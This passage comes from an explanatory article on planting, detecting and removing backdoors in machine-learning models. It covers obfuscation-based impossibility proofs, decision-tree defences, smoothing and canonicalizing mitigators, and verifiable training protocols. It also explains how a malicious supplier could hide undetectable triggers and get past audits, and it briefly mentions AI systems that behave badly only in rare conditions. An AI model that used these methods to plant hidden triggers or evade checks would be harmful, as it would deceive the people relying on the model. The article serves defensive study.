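In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a construction that shows how this is possible. It starts with a random seed, stretches it to twice its length with a pseudorandom generator, and cuts the result into left and right halves. It then does the same to each half. After three rounds there are eight strings, one for each three-bit input, where 0 means "go left" and 1 means "go right". The function's output is the first bit of the string at the end of the path.

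To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands out three of these strings instead of the original seed. The left half from the first round gives the outputs for the four inputs that start with 0. The string for "right, right" gives the outputs for 110 and 111, and the string for 100 gives the output for that input. The output for 101, the one remaining input, depends on a seed that the recipient never gets. For n-bit inputs, the punctured key contains n strings.

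### The impossibility proof

Write C_K for the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K and outputs one bit, and Obf for the obfuscator. The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, chooses K at random, and uses

f = Obf(C_K)

as the original function. After seeing the random trigger x*, the attacker builds

f* = Obf("if x = x*, output 1 − C_K(x*); otherwise use the punctured key").

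The circuit stores 1 − C_K(x*) as a single bit, so f* doesn't contain the full key. The two functions disagree only on x*, a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of inputs. The attacker pads the programs to equal size before obfuscating them.

The defender has to tell (f, x), where x is a fresh random input, from (f*, x*). To show that this is infeasible, the proof uses a third circuit that never appears in the game:

f̃ = Obf("if x = x*, output C_K(x*); otherwise use the punctured key").

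This circuit stores the right answer for x* instead of the wrong one, so it behaves exactly like f. The proof then goes from the honest pair to the backdoored one in three steps:

(f, x) → (f, x*) → (f̃, x*) → (f*, x*).

Replacing x with x* changes nothing, because both are random inputs chosen independently of f.

Replacing f with f̃ changes the program but not its behaviour. An efficient defender that could detect the change would break the obfuscator's security.

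Replacing f̃ with f* flips the stored bit. Suppose an efficient defender could tell these two circuits apart with an advantage of 0.2. Someone who has x*, the punctured key and a bit that is either the true value C_K(x*) or a coin toss could then use the defender to test which it is. They would store the bit in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and give it to the defender. The defender would receive f̃ if the bit is the true value, and f̃ or f* with equal probability if it is a coin toss. The test therefore has an advantage of 0.1, which contradicts the security of the punctured key.

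Each step adds at most a negligible advantage, so the total is negligible too. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument because the intermediate pairs mix features of the two pairs being compared.

### What the circuit result means for the bank

With the signature backdoor, the bank couldn't find a trigger, but it could run the verifier to recognise one when it arrived. Here the bank has both the complete circuit and the trigger, and still can't tell that anything is wrong. The only obstacle is computational, because with unlimited time the bank could try every key until it found one that matched the circuit on almost all inputs, then check whether the output on x* was right.

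A bank would reject the original function in this proof as a loan classifier after the first accuracy test, because its decisions look random. But Snoogle could build a model that uses a sensible scoring rule for the 90% of applicants who are clear cases and a pseudorandom function for the other 10%. If the random applicant who bribes Snoogle is a clear case, the bank can catch the exception by relearning the scoring rule. The backdoor can hide only among the borderline applicants, where the model's ordinary decisions are already unpredictable. For them, the same proof applies and the bank can only guess, so it fails in about 5% of games.

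The attack may not need an assumption as strong as obfuscation. ARC notes that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides the punctured point, might be enough.

### Counting questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which contains the decision. The tree's size is its number of leaves. The defender runs the tree once on the input, counts the different questions along its path, and rejects the input if there are too many.

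Suppose a loan record contains 30 yes-or-no answers, and all 2³⁰ possible records are equally likely. The original tree first splits applicants by whether they have a job. It then splits those with jobs by whether they have debts, and those without jobs by whether they own a home. A quarter of all records reach each of the four leaves after these two splits. An applicant with a job and debts is refused a loan and bribes Snoogle.

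Changing that leaf to "approve" would change a quarter of all decisions, so Snoogle has to separate this applicant from everyone else at the leaf. Each extra question only halves the group. If Snoogle may change at most one decision in 25 million, it needs 23 more questions. The new tree has only 27 leaves, so it isn't suspiciously large, but this applicant's path through it is 25 questions long.

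Suppose the bank knows that trees in the class have at most 50 leaves, and it will accept a 1% failure rate. Following the proof, the bank rejects any input whose leaf holds at most 1/5,000 of records, which means any input that takes 13 or more questions. An honest tree may have leaves that deep, but 50 of them would together hold at most 1% of records, so the bank raises few false alarms.

Snoogle can't avoid detection by rearranging the whole tree. Consider the records that reach the same leaf as the trigger in both the original tree and the new one. The trees disagree on all of these records because they disagree on the trigger. If the trigger's paths in the two trees contain a and b questions, reaching both leaves requires at most a + b particular answers, so these records make up at least a 2^−(a+b) share of all records. For this share to be below one in 25 million, a + b must be at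 least 25. Since a is 2, the trigger's path in the new tree must contain at least 23 questions.

This defence needs no examples and takes about as long as making one decision. Algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples at least proportional to the size of the problem, and the voting strategy would have to run such an algorithm hundreds of times. It is also unclear whether any efficient algorithm can learn these trees from random examples alone. Known algorithms can learn them efficiently if they can choose the inputs, which is possible here because the defender has the tree and can run it on any input. Relearning would therefore work too, but counting questions takes far less computation.

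The proof works only if the answers are independent or nearly so, and in real loan records they aren't. An applicant with a steady job and a paid-off house might answer 13 related questions the same way as thousands of others, so a long path wouldn't mean a rare applicant. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when the inputs aren't uniform.

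### Thomas Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the function computes its output on the given input. Counting questions is mechanistic, but relearning isn't, because it uses only the function's outputs.

For a Boolean formula, the obvious mechanistic defence is to look at the inputs to each gate and check whether any gate is in a state that would be rare for a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. Write ∨ for "or", and put variables next to each other for "and". With four variables, the original function is f = x₄x₃ and the backdoored one is

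f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so the two functions disagree only on the input 1110, where f is 0 and f* is 1. No gate does anything unusual on this input. For example, the first "or" receives a 1 from x₁ and a 0 from x₄x₂, as it does for three eighths of all inputs.

The formula extends to any number of variables. With 30 variables, the two functions disagree on about one input in a billion, but every gate still receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one eighth of the time. Looking at all the gates at once doesn't help either, because the full pattern across them is rare for ordinary inputs too.

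Multiplying out the formula makes the backdoor obvious. With 30 variables, the term x₁x₂…x₂₉ equals 1 only on the trigger and one other input. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defender could rewrite the formula before checking it. If its assumptions hold, the impossibility proof shows that no efficient rewriting method can expose every backdoor in general circuits, but it does not settle whether such a method exists for formulas.

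### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues' main open question is whether, under reasonable hardness assumptions, polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. Circuits of logarithmic depth can compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so this class includes Read's example.

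Learning can't provide a general defence for these shallow circuits. Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that no efficient algorithm can PAC learn them if it is hard to find cube roots modulo the product of two large secret primes, a problem closely related to breaking RSA encryption. The impossibility proof doesn't rule out other defences, because it requires the obfuscated circuits to be shallow too, and obfuscation doesn't guarantee this.

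An attacker can add an exception to a shallow circuit and keep the circuit shallow. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that an exception for one pattern of t input bits takes at most 2t + 2 extra gates. For a pattern covering all of a 1,024-bit record, that is 2,050 gates, and a circuit of depth 12 would grow to at most 13. But an exception added this way is easy to see, because it is a block of gates that compares the input with a fixed pattern. As of December 2026, it seems to be an open question whether an attacker can hide the exception from a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger.

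### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

The decision-tree defence works because the length of the path to a leaf shows how rarely inputs reach it. A defender who instead ran the tree on random records would need tens of millions of runs to reach a given leaf at depth 25 even once. A mechanistic defence for neural networks would need a similar way to judge from the weights how often some part of the computation becomes active.

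The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been working on this kind of estimate, though its main concern is AI systems that behave badly only in rare situations. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes its first experiments, which compared methods for estimating how often small language models would output a particular rare token.

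The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how many samples such a method could save. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability only by watching for disasters would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

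In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gave a method for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers, when their weights are random. Starting from the distribution of the inputs, the method approximates how each layer changes the averages, variances and higher-order correlations, without running the network on any input. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much arithmetic as running the network on N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

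That is still far from what the bank needs. With as much computation as a million runs of the model, the method could estimate probabilities down to around 10⁻⁸, but a 128-bit pattern has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. No efficient estimator can reveal a white-box undetectable backdoor by examining the model alone, because it could then be used to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which undetectability rules out. A mechanistic estimate could help only once the bank has a particular input to examine.

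The method also doesn't yet work on trained networks, because training can make specific higher-order correlations important and the current algorithm doesn't track them. ARC hopes to record which ones matter as training proceeds. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the group's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist, but puts the chance of finding them without much more difficulty than training the networks below 50%. The post puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

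### Where trained networks might fall

Nobody has proved whether the networks that companies train are efficiently defendable. The class of all polynomial-size networks is not efficiently defendable if the assumptions behind the circuit proof hold, because networks can simulate circuits. But ordinary training produces only some of these networks, and nobody has described mathematically which ones.

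Honest networks may be learnable because training produced them by fitting examples, so a defender with similar resources might recover nearly the same function by training on the network's outputs. But the match may not be close enough. If the relearned models disagree with an honest network on 2% of applications, the bank will get about 20,000 false alarms per million. These disagreements are also likely to involve borderline cases, where a backdoor would be easiest to hide.

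ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the exact construction in the impossibility proof, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. As evidence, it points out that researchers still can't understand most of what happens inside trained networks. This is weak evidence of computational hardness, because people can't understand a network with random weights either, yet ARC's own algorithm can predict its average output from the weights.

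Whether a model can be defended also depends on how the backdoor was installed. Kaneko points out that the attacker in the circuit proof chooses the function directly, so the limit on what training labels can install doesn't apply. Snoogle can do the same by writing the weights itself, so the backdoored model could be any network that fits the agreed architecture, including an obfuscated one.

The relearning defence requires only the honest function to be learnable. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the original function must come from training on a dataset, or in which the attacker has limited computing power. If someone proved that ordinary training produces functions that a defender can efficiently relearn to high accuracy, a bank could detect sufficiently rare backdoors with random triggers, even if Snoogle had obfuscated the altered model.

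## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

The bank doesn't need to know whether its model has a backdoor if it can get safe decisions from the model either way. This approach is called mitigation. One co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there weren't any. Overwriting the digits that might hold a signature is a simple example, but it stops only one kind of backdoor. The methods below aim to work regardless of which mechanism Snoogle used.

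### Averaging over nearby inputs

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing, an existing defence against adversarial examples, to neutralise backdoors. The bank makes many copies of a customer's record, adds random noise to every entry of each copy, and averages the model's scores for them. If h(x) is the model's score for record x, between −1 and 1, the smoothed score h̃(x) is the average of h(x + t), where the entries of t are independent normal random numbers with standard deviation σ.

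Snoogle's trick needs two nearby records, x and x′, with very different scores. If they are much closer together than σ, the noisy copies of x have almost the same distribution as those of x′, so the two averages must be close too. The smoothed scores differ by at most

e√2 · ‖x − x′‖/σ,

where e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for any model, which is essential because Snoogle built it. The number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the record. About 1,500 noisy copies are enough to estimate the smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99.9% probability.

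Smoothing also blurs real differences between customers. Suppose records have d entries and are spread evenly over some region, and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Smoothing then raises the model's average error by at most 2Lσ√d. If these assumptions fail, the bank can still measure the loss of accuracy on held-out data.

The bank has to make σ larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so it needs a limit on how large that change can be. The Fourier key described earlier changes ten of 10,000 entries by about two units each and has length 6.3. The bound guarantees that this key moves the score by no more than 0.5 only if σ is at least about 48. If each entry typically varies by about one unit between customers, the noise would be about 48 times as large as that variation. The theorem could then guarantee an added error below 0.1 only if any two typical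 customers had true scores within about 0.0015 of each other. This is a worst-case bound, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which smoothed networks remained accurate. But if Snoogle knows σ, it can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. In the extreme case, enough noise to stop the backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary records.

Snoogle can also defeat smoothing without a large change. Smoothing makes the model treat similar records alike, but not necessarily correctly. Snoogle can pick one favoured customer in advance and make the model approve every record in a wide region around that customer's. The noisy copies then all get approved, so the customer does too. Hardly any other real record falls in the region, so the model's measured accuracy doesn't change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024; presented at STOC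 2025) raises this objection and proposes a different kind of mitigation.

### A program that corrects itself

One approach is to query the model at points far from the suspicious input. It comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 10,000, keeping only the last four digits, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 7,000 + 5,000, choose a random number u, such as 3,700, and call the program three times:

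1. 7,000 + 3,700 gives 700.
2. 5,000 − 3,700 gives 1,300.
3. 700 + 1,300 gives 2,000.

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three calls return correct results. Each call fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed with probability at least 55%. Repeating this 2,000 times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below one in 20,000, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

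This wouldn't stop a saboteur, who can choose where the errors go. If the program fails whenever the first number is 7,000, only one input in 10,000 is affected, but the first call above always fails. A defence against backdoors needs each query, taken by itself, to be a random draw from the ordinary inputs. An accurate model then answers nearly all such queries correctly, wherever the saboteur put the errors. The queries can still depend on each other, and the defender uses that dependence to work out the answer for the original input.

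### What counts as removal

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly. Many different models may be accurate enough for the bank, and anyone who chooses among them maliciously counts as an attacker with a backdoor. The defence, which they call canonicalization, replaces that choice with one the attacker can't influence.

A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model f and draw labelled examples from the real-world distribution D. For each D, the defender fixes a canonical distribution over clean models, defined without any reference to f. It could be the distribution of models that the bank would get by training honestly itself. The mitigator is secure if, for every f with error at most ε₀, it produces a model g such that

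- g has error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability, and
- the distribution of g is within a negligible total variation distance of the canonical distribution.

Therefore, whichever accurate model Snoogle delivers, the bank will end up with practically the same distribution of models. A weaker definition, for models that output a number, requires the output on every input to be within δ of a canonical function's output, except with negligible probability.

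Neither definition guarantees the right answer on every input. The canonical model can have natural weaknesses, and Snoogle can look for them like anyone else, but it can't choose where they are.

The bank can check f's accuracy on labelled data. But each method also assumes that D has a particular structure, which the bank usually has to take on trust.

A bank with enough data and computing power could always discard Snoogle's model and train its own, so mitigation is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model. A local mitigator can use far fewer resources because it produces only the output for one given input.

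### Recovering a rule from its large coefficients

The global method applies to records made up of n yes-or-no answers, written as +1 and −1, where all 2ⁿ records are equally likely. Any function of such a record is a weighted sum of products of answers, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Suppose the bank should approve an applicant when at least two of the first three answers are favourable. This rule is

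½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

which equals +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". It has four nonzero coefficients, each of size ½. A function is τ-heavy if all its nonzero coefficients have size at least τ, so this one is ½-heavy.

The mitigator first finds the large coefficients of Snoogle's model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool in cryptography. With 1,000 answers there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible products, too many to check individually, so the algorithm queries the model to estimate the combined weight of whole groups of products, discards the groups with little weight, and splits the rest. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 16 coefficients can have size ¼ or more.

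The mitigator keeps the list of products and discards the model's coefficients. It then estimates new coefficients from the bank's own labelled data, builds a function from them, and approves the loan if the function's output is positive.

Snoogle can influence the result only through the list, and the proof shows that the list is almost always the same. If the model and the true rule each disagree with the real labels on at most one record in 576, the model's coefficients can differ from the rule's by at most 1/6. In Snoogle's model, the four products in the rule then have coefficients of size at least 1/3, and all others are at most 1/6. A cut-off between these two values finds exactly the right four, whatever else Snoogle has done. The final model's error can be slightly more than four times the permitted error, or about 0.7% here.

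The method can save a great deal of computation. For example, the known method for learning decision trees of depth at most log₂ n from random examples takes time that grows like a power of n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists even for a simpler class of functions. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can choose which inputs to submit to Snoogle's model.

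However, these trees can have coefficients as small as 2/n, which are easy to hide. With 1,024 questions, the theorem applies only if the model is wrong on at most about one record in 38 million. The real labels must fit the tree equally well, and loan repayments are never that predictable.

### Two points on a line

The local methods apply to records of n real numbers, spread evenly over a bounded convex region such as a ball. The simplest method assumes that the true score is nearly linear, meaning close to a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. Snoogle may choose the record x\* that the bank wants to score.

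A linear function changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so two other points on a line through x\* are enough to work out its value at x\*. The mitigator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random record x.
2. Extend the line from x\* through x to the edge of the region. Call the length of this segment t.
3. Choose a second point x′ on the segment, at distance t·v^(1/n) from x\*, where v is a random number between 0 and 1.
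4. Query the model at x and x′, and extrapolate to x\*.
5. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

The formula in step 3 makes x′ a uniformly random record too. Choosing x′ evenly along the segment wouldn't, because in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, a random point in the ball has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being within half a radius of the centre. If x\* is the centre, a point chosen evenly along the segment would be that close half the time.

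If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x\*, the estimate is (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′). Suppose the distances are 0.99 and 0.98, and the model's scores f(x) and f(x′) are 4.98 and 4.96. Then λ is 99, and the estimate is −98 × 4.98 + 99 × 4.96 = 3.

Both points are usually close to the far end of the segment, so the mitigator extrapolates over a distance about n times the gap between them. This magnifies errors. If the second score were off by 0.001, the estimate would be off by 0.099. The mitigator therefore ignores pairs for which |λ| is larger than 4n, which leaves at least an eighth of the pairs. In the worst case, the bad answers are concentrated among the remaining pairs, but if the model is accurate on 99% of records, at most about a third of the remaining estimates are bad, so the median is still reliable.

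The number of queries doesn't depend on n. With at most 6,400 queries, the chance of failure is below 0.02%. The trigger never reaches the model, so a valid signature in x\* has no effect.

Guaranteeing a result within δ, though, requires the model's scores to be within δ/(20n) of the real labels on 99% of records. For n = 100 entries and δ = 0.1, that margin is 0.00005. The real labels must also be that close to a linear function.

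The mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number proportional to n. But the bank first has to check the model's accuracy. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of scores are wrong, it needs about 300 labelled records, all of which the model must score correctly. If each record has only 100 entries, the bank could probably use those 300 records to fit its own linear model. The method saves labelled data only when records are much longer, and Snoogle's model then has to be even more precise.

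Snoogle can also still place the result anywhere within the permitted margin of δ, which could decide a borderline application. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore give an improved version for labels that equal a linear function plus independent, symmetric noise. It compares the model's scores with real labels on random records to estimate any bias that Snoogle has built in, then subtracts that estimate. The corrected results are symmetric around the true value, though some may still be far off.

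The mitigator combines the estimates by dividing them into batches, taking the median of each batch, and averaging the medians. The more common method, which averages within batches first, would fail here because, if a third of the estimates could be arbitrarily bad, most batches of two or more would contain a bad one. Taking medians first removes the outliers, and the symmetry ensures that the final average is unbiased. Snoogle can make the result more variable, but it can't push the average score of a chosen applicant up or down.

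The improved version also reduces how much the error grows. With about √n · ln n labelled examples and twice as many queries, an error of δ/n in the model grows to only δ/n^(1/10) in the result. The theorem guarantees this only when n is large enough, which by its formula means more than 10⁵¹ entries. At realistic sizes, the useful part of the guarantee is the lack of bias.

### Polynomials

A similar method works if the true score is close to a polynomial of degree d. The mitigator picks d + 1 random records on a line through x\*, fits a polynomial in one variable to the model's scores, and reads off its value at x\*. The number of queries grows in proportion to d and again doesn't depend on n. Learning the polynomial from scratch would take a number of labelled examples that grows as n raised to a power proportional to d.

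The model's error must now be smaller than the permitted error by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, which is about four billion for a quadratic function of 100 entries (n = 100, d = 2). To get a score within 0.1, the bank would need a model accurate to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, beyond the usual precision of the 32-bit numbers in which much software stores scores. A quadratic function of 100 entries has 5,151 coefficients, so a bank with several thousand good labelled records might do better to fit its own.

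Better algebra can't remove this problem entirely. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the function that is zero everywhere with (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2), for even d and x in a ball of radius 1. The second function equals 1 at the centre, but with 10,000 entries and d = 2, the two differ by 0.01 or more on only about 2 × 10⁻²² of the ball. A model that outputs zero everywhere is therefore extremely accurate for both, and nobody can tell which function is the true one by querying the model, however many queries they make. If the bank wants the true value at the centre, where every entry is average, it has to demand a far more accurate model.

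### The price of removal

These methods rely on the true labels having a simple structure, which lets them defeat backdoors that nobody can detect. Without an assumption like this, mitigation can't use fewer resources than learning from scratch. If the labels follow no pattern, a query to Snoogle's model, like a labelled example, reveals the label of one input and nothing about any other.

Some structure in the labels isn't enough if the inputs can have any distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show this using a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman. Suppose an algorithm learns by querying a labelling function and works for every distribution of inputs. Someone without query access can collect a moderately large set of labelled examples and run the algorithm as if those were the only inputs. They can answer all its queries from the set, and what it learns will also work on new inputs. Queries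 therefore save very little data. The argument doesn't apply to an algorithm that works only on evenly spread inputs, because a finite set of examples isn't evenly spread. That is why the theorems assume a particular distribution.

Real loan records don't fill a ball evenly, and their yes-or-no entries aren't independent coin tosses. People with high incomes tend to have larger savings, for example. If the bank uses the line method on such data, many of its queries may describe customers who could never exist. A held-out accuracy test doesn't check the model's answers to those queries, so Snoogle could corrupt those answers at will. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence, and list as an open question whether mitigation is also possible for broader families of distributions that are common in real data.

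### Who chooses the input?

In the attacker-defender game of Christiano and colleagues, the bank can also wait for an input before acting. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the attacker and nature nearly swap roles between the two settings.

| | Runtime detection game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input distribution and the original function or true labels | The attacker | Nature |
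| Who chooses the input to be checked | Chance | The attacker |
| Labels | Match a function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| The defender's access to the model | Complete description | Queries only |
| Correctly labelled examples | None | Used by some methods |
| The defender's task | Recover the original function's output on this input | Give an output that hardly depends on the supplier's choice |

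Snoogle's profile-cleaning service, which didn't fit the game, does fit the mitigation setting, since Snoogle decides how to alter each record.

The trigger in the game has to be random because an attacker who chose it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they differ. The two polynomials above are nearly such a pair. Mitigation can let the attacker choose the input because the assumptions about the labels limit how far two plausible functions can differ at that input. The limit is fairly tight for linear functions, but it loosens quickly for polynomials as the degree rises, which is why the model has to be so precise.

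### Computing after the input arrives

A local mitigator does most of its work after it sees the input. Is that a real advantage, or could the defender do all the work beforehand and publish a finished model? Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, began a theoretical study of related questions for adversarial inputs. They later revised it with Anastasiia Struss under the title *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*

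In the revised version, a defender trains a model and publishes it with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The attacker studies the model and sends a batch of inputs. The defender succeeds if it answers most of them correctly, or if it flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. A fixed defence must use the published model's answers, while an active defence can compute further after the batch arrives.

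Gluch and colleagues prove that an active defence can be strictly stronger than a fixed one. They construct a task for which a defender with a training budget of S steps can resist attackers with a similar budget if it can use roughly √S additional steps to process the inputs it receives. Every fixed defence with the same training budget fails, even against some much weaker attackers. A similar result holds when the limit is on labelled examples rather than steps.

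The task uses a long computation that parallel processing can't speed up much. Each question contains a certified intermediate result from some step ℓ, and a correct answer is a certified result from step ℓ + √ℓ or later. For a question at step 1,000,000, the answer must reach at least step 1,001,000. Half the questions are encrypted, which hides the step number.

The attacker attacks a fixed model by feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions. Each correct answer moves the computation forward, so it would pass step 10¹² after about two million rounds. If the defender's training budget allowed only 10¹² steps, the model must eventually fail. The attacker then encrypts a question the model can't answer, so that it looks like any other. An active defender can answer this question by continuing the computation from where it stops, without decrypting anything, because the encryption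 scheme allows calculations on encrypted data.

The proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, and it works only because a question can have many correct answers, so a difference between two answers doesn't show that either is wrong. No such gap exists for classification. If each input has just one correct label, a fixed defence can do the extra computation itself and flag any input on which the result differs from the published model's answer.

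Evidence from practice is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they had more computation per question. They also cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues in which none of the defences that adapt to each input improved on fixed defences, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the model.

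The theorem covers malicious inputs to a model that the defender trained itself, whereas the bank gets its model from Snoogle, and that model may itself be malicious. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the bank could neutralise a planted backdoor by using more computation on each applicant.

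## Can checking the training replace checking the model?

If the bank can't find a backdoor by inspecting the model, it could ask Snoogle to prove how it made the model. In verifiable delegation, the trainer convinces the client that it ran a stated algorithm on stated data, and the client does far less computation than the training took. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this as a way to stop backdoors during training, but only if the proof also covers the random numbers used in training.

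### Proving a computation without repeating it

Snoogle first publishes a commitment to the training data and the starting weights, which is a short fingerprint of those files. Snoogle can't change the files afterwards without being caught, but it can reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint. Training is a very long list of simple operations, and Snoogle proves that it carried out all of them correctly, from the committed data and starting weights to the weights it delivers.

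Most of these operations multiply large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. The sumcheck protocol is a standard tool for proving such sums. In each round, the bank sends a random number and Snoogle answers with a short formula that must agree with its previous answer. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). If Snoogle starts with a false total, its answers will almost certainly fail to agree at some point.

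### Altered random numbers

If the proof treats the random starting weights as an input, Snoogle can choose any weights, including a first layer that hides a Fourier key. The proof would then be valid even though the model contained a backdoor.

The bank has to control where the numbers come from, because inspecting them doesn't reveal the key. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the bank supplies the numbers, Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers generate them together.

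The simplest option is for the bank to supply the random numbers itself. It can send Snoogle a short random seed, which an agreed public function, such as a cryptographic hash, expands into all the numbers the training needs. The bank should send the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the data and the algorithm, so that Snoogle can't adapt them to the seed.

Proving correct sampling is harder, because randomness depends on how someone chose the numbers, not on the numbers themselves. But Snoogle can prove that it used a public function to expand a seed into the weights. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) report in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing proofs of training start from the data and a random seed. If the proof covers the expansion, it should block the Fourier backdoor even when Snoogle picks the seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible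 values, while the chance that a random table with 1,200 hidden units fits a given key is about 10⁻⁸³⁹. If the public function behaves like a random one, almost certainly no seed produces a backdoored table for any key.

Snoogle could still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. If one honestly trained model in a million approves a particular bad loan, Snoogle would have to train about a million models to find one, which is feasible for a small classifier. To prevent this, the seed could come from a public source whose output nobody can predict when Snoogle makes its commitment. *SciCheck* (2026) similarly uses the hash of the next block on a public ledger to choose which parts of a training run to check.

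Some proposals don't control the starting point. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), the trainer commits to the initial weights and proves that it ran one training step from them. As described, the proof doesn't cover how the trainer chose those weights, so a planted first layer would pass. In *OVIG* (2026), the task description fixes the initial model, the seeds and the order of the data before training, and the committee that checks the run adds no randomness. If Snoogle wrote the description, the committee could repeat the training exactly and still end up with Snoogle's backdoor.

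### Flipping a coin with Snoogle

If the bank supplies the seed, a regulator who also relies on the model has to trust the bank's choice. A seed that the bank and Snoogle generate together avoids this, as long as they aren't colluding. If each simply announced a random string and they combined the two, whoever spoke last could choose the result. Committing to a string first solves the problem. With four-bit strings, the protocol works like this:

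1. Snoogle picks a random string, say 1011, adds a long random padding, and sends the bank a hash of the two.
2. The bank picks a random string, say 0110, and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals 1011 and the padding, and the bank checks that they produce the hash it received.
4. Both sides write 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101.

If the bank's string is random, all 16 results are equally likely, because Snoogle had to fix its own string before seeing the bank's. If Snoogle's string is random, the bank can't influence the result, because the hash doesn't reveal Snoogle's choice. Without the padding, the bank could hash all 16 possible strings and see which one matched Snoogle's hash.

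Snoogle learns the result first, so it can refuse to complete step 3 if it dislikes the result. If the bank agrees to start again, Snoogle gets a second try, which for a single coin toss raises its chance of getting the side it wants from 1/2 to 3/4. The bank should therefore treat a refusal as cheating, not as a technical fault.

The same method works with several servers. Each commits to a string before any of them reveals its own, and the combined result is random if at least one server is honest and all of them complete the protocol.

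### When the supplier writes the recipe

So far, we have assumed that the bank knows which algorithm it wants and lacks only the computers to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the problem is considerably harder when Snoogle also provides the expertise, and they leave that case for future work. In that case, Snoogle chooses the algorithm, the architecture and the data, so a proof of faithful execution shows only that Snoogle followed the procedure it chose.

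That recipe can contain the backdoor. The training data might include a few hundred records with a secret pattern, all labelled "approve". The instructions might set the initial weights to a fixed list of recommended values instead of choosing them by coin flip. Or training might start from a base model that Snoogle made earlier. In each case, Snoogle could still produce a valid proof.

An expert working for the bank might notice such tricks in the recipe, but only if the bank can read it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know it. The proofs do hide the data, so the bank couldn't search it for strange records. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also hides the architecture and the procedure, and shows the auditor only a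 hash of them. That design protects trade secrets and may satisfy a regulator who wants to know how much computing power a company used. But it is little use against backdoors, because the bank would learn only that Snoogle followed a recipe the bank has never seen.

### How much training can anyone prove?

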